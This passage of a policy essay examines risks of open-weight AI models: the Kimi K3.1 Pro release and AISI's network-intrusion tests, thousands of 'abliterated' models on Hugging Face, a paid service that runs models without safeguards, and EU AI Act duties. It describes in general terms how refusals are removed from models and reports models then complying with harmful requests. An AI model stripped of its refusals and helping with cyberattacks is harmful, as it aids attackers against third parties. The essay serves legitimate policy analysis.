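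The effect may be small because hacking is largely ordinary programming skill. A model that can repair a large program can probably also find ways to break it, and a developer can't remove the underlying skill without ruining the product. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its training data contained, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether a short fine-tune would restore the lost points.

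Moonshot says open weights should not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software. This is close to the marginal-risk argument, and DeepSeek's higher score supports it. However, closed models aren't directly comparable, because their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts.

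### What happened after the release

The Kimi K3.1 Pro weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an "unrestricted" version there.

On 8 December AISI published its own tests, in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. On three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. No open model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

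This was a big change from July, when AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the older Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

AISI's results also complicate the argument that releasing Kimi added little risk. In Moonshot's test, a rival open model was already better than Kimi at exploiting a single flaw. But in AISI's tests, which require a long series of steps across a network, Kimi did something no earlier open model had done. Whether a release adds risk can therefore depend on which ability is tested.

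According to Faisal, AISI tested Kimi through Moonshot's online service rather than from downloaded weights, so the tests show what the released model can do but not what a modified version could. An attacker would have had little reason to modify Kimi for these tasks, because it didn't refuse any of them.

### Language models with their refusals removed

Other developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some people remove the refusals and share the modified models. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a language model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards.

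Like the number of NSFW models on Civitai, this number doesn't measure harm. Some people want such a model for security research or fiction, or because they find refusals annoying. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more.

Some uploaders advertise their models for attacks. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it has to decide what a model without refusals was designed for. It faced much the same problem with LoRAs of actresses uploaded under meaningless names. Hugging Face removed one hacking model in October, but its uploader still offered several others in November, including one that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests.

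Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to comply but doesn't give it new knowledge or skills. If the developer has kept dangerous biology out of the model, it still can't explain that biology. But open models can often already hack. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, another open model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

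This trade also has something like an undressing app. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service that runs open models without their safeguards. Customers don't need a powerful computer or the skill to modify a model, so such a service could matter most to beginners.

### Which links keep their force

App stores and advertising platforms have almost none of the power to limit abuse of language models that they have with image models, since an attacker can type requests into any program that runs a language model. Payment companies can refuse to serve a subscription service like the one Mills describes, but they can't stop someone from downloading a model for free.

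Controls on model-sharing sites keep some of their value for more capable open models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the models to everybody. The case for deleting celebrity LoRAs is similar, although copies survive elsewhere and a skilled group needs only one.

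Cloud computing companies may matter more for these models than for image models. Stable Diffusion ran on a gaming computer, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of about twenty of the chips that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so most people would have to rent it or use a company that already runs the model.

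Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies offering a particular model know their customers are using it, and that developers could work with these companies to detect misuse. A company that only rents out computers may not know what runs on them. This kind of control also depends on models being large, so it will weaken if smaller models become as capable.

### What EU law asks of developers, modifiers and hosts

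The EU's AI Act places most duties on the original developer. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most developers must also supply technical documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk, including those who publish the weights, must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

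Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests a threshold: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Since the computing power needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, an attacker could do some 600 times as much hostile fine-tuning as O'Brien and colleagues did before reaching the threshold. Training a LoRA or removing refusals also takes very little computing power. The rule reasonably exempts small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, but it also exempts people who use little computing power to make a model much more dangerous. Other laws may still apply to them. For example, someone who builds a fine-tune into an undressing service can break the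 EU's ban on such services.

Under the AI Act, the developer who uploads a model remains its provider, and a site that only hosts the model doesn't become one. The site's main duties come from the Digital Services Act. It must let people report illegal content, handle those reports and explain any removals. It can become liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, but it doesn't have to search everything it stores. A language model without refusals is probably not illegal in itself, so a report about one may not require the site to do anything.

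### The case for withholding some weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes several tiers of access, chosen for each model according to a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and Petropoulos also want standards for when openness is justified, and warn that without substantial progress each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

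The argument for caution is mainly that nobody can undo a release. If there is a small chance of enormous harm, waiting may be justified even without proof that the model is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* differs from Kapoor and colleagues mainly in calling for evidence of safety before a release, while they want evidence that a release adds risk before anyone restricts it.

The image case helps to show when each approach makes sense. Abuse of image models causes many separate harms, so researchers can observe the effects of one release and developers can do better with the next, although this doesn't help the people already depicted. With biological attacks, the first clear evidence of the danger might be a disaster.

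Withholding models also has drawbacks. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models increase transparency, let many people test them and make the market less concentrated. One developer's decision to withhold a model also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one, which could happen within about half a year, judging by AISI's estimate of the gap.

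A few months' lead for closed models could still help against cyberattacks, because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good open models. It would help less against biological weapons, since developing a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks usually takes longer. To gain more time, the leading developers in China and the United States would have to agree on which abilities should stay closed and who tests for them.

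A Tech Policy Press proposal would require developers to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. This avoids a special rule for open models, but their developers would still find it harder to comply, because the safeguards have to keep working after other people can modify the model. Moonshot's results suggest that removing training data may not be enough to keep a model from helping with hacking.
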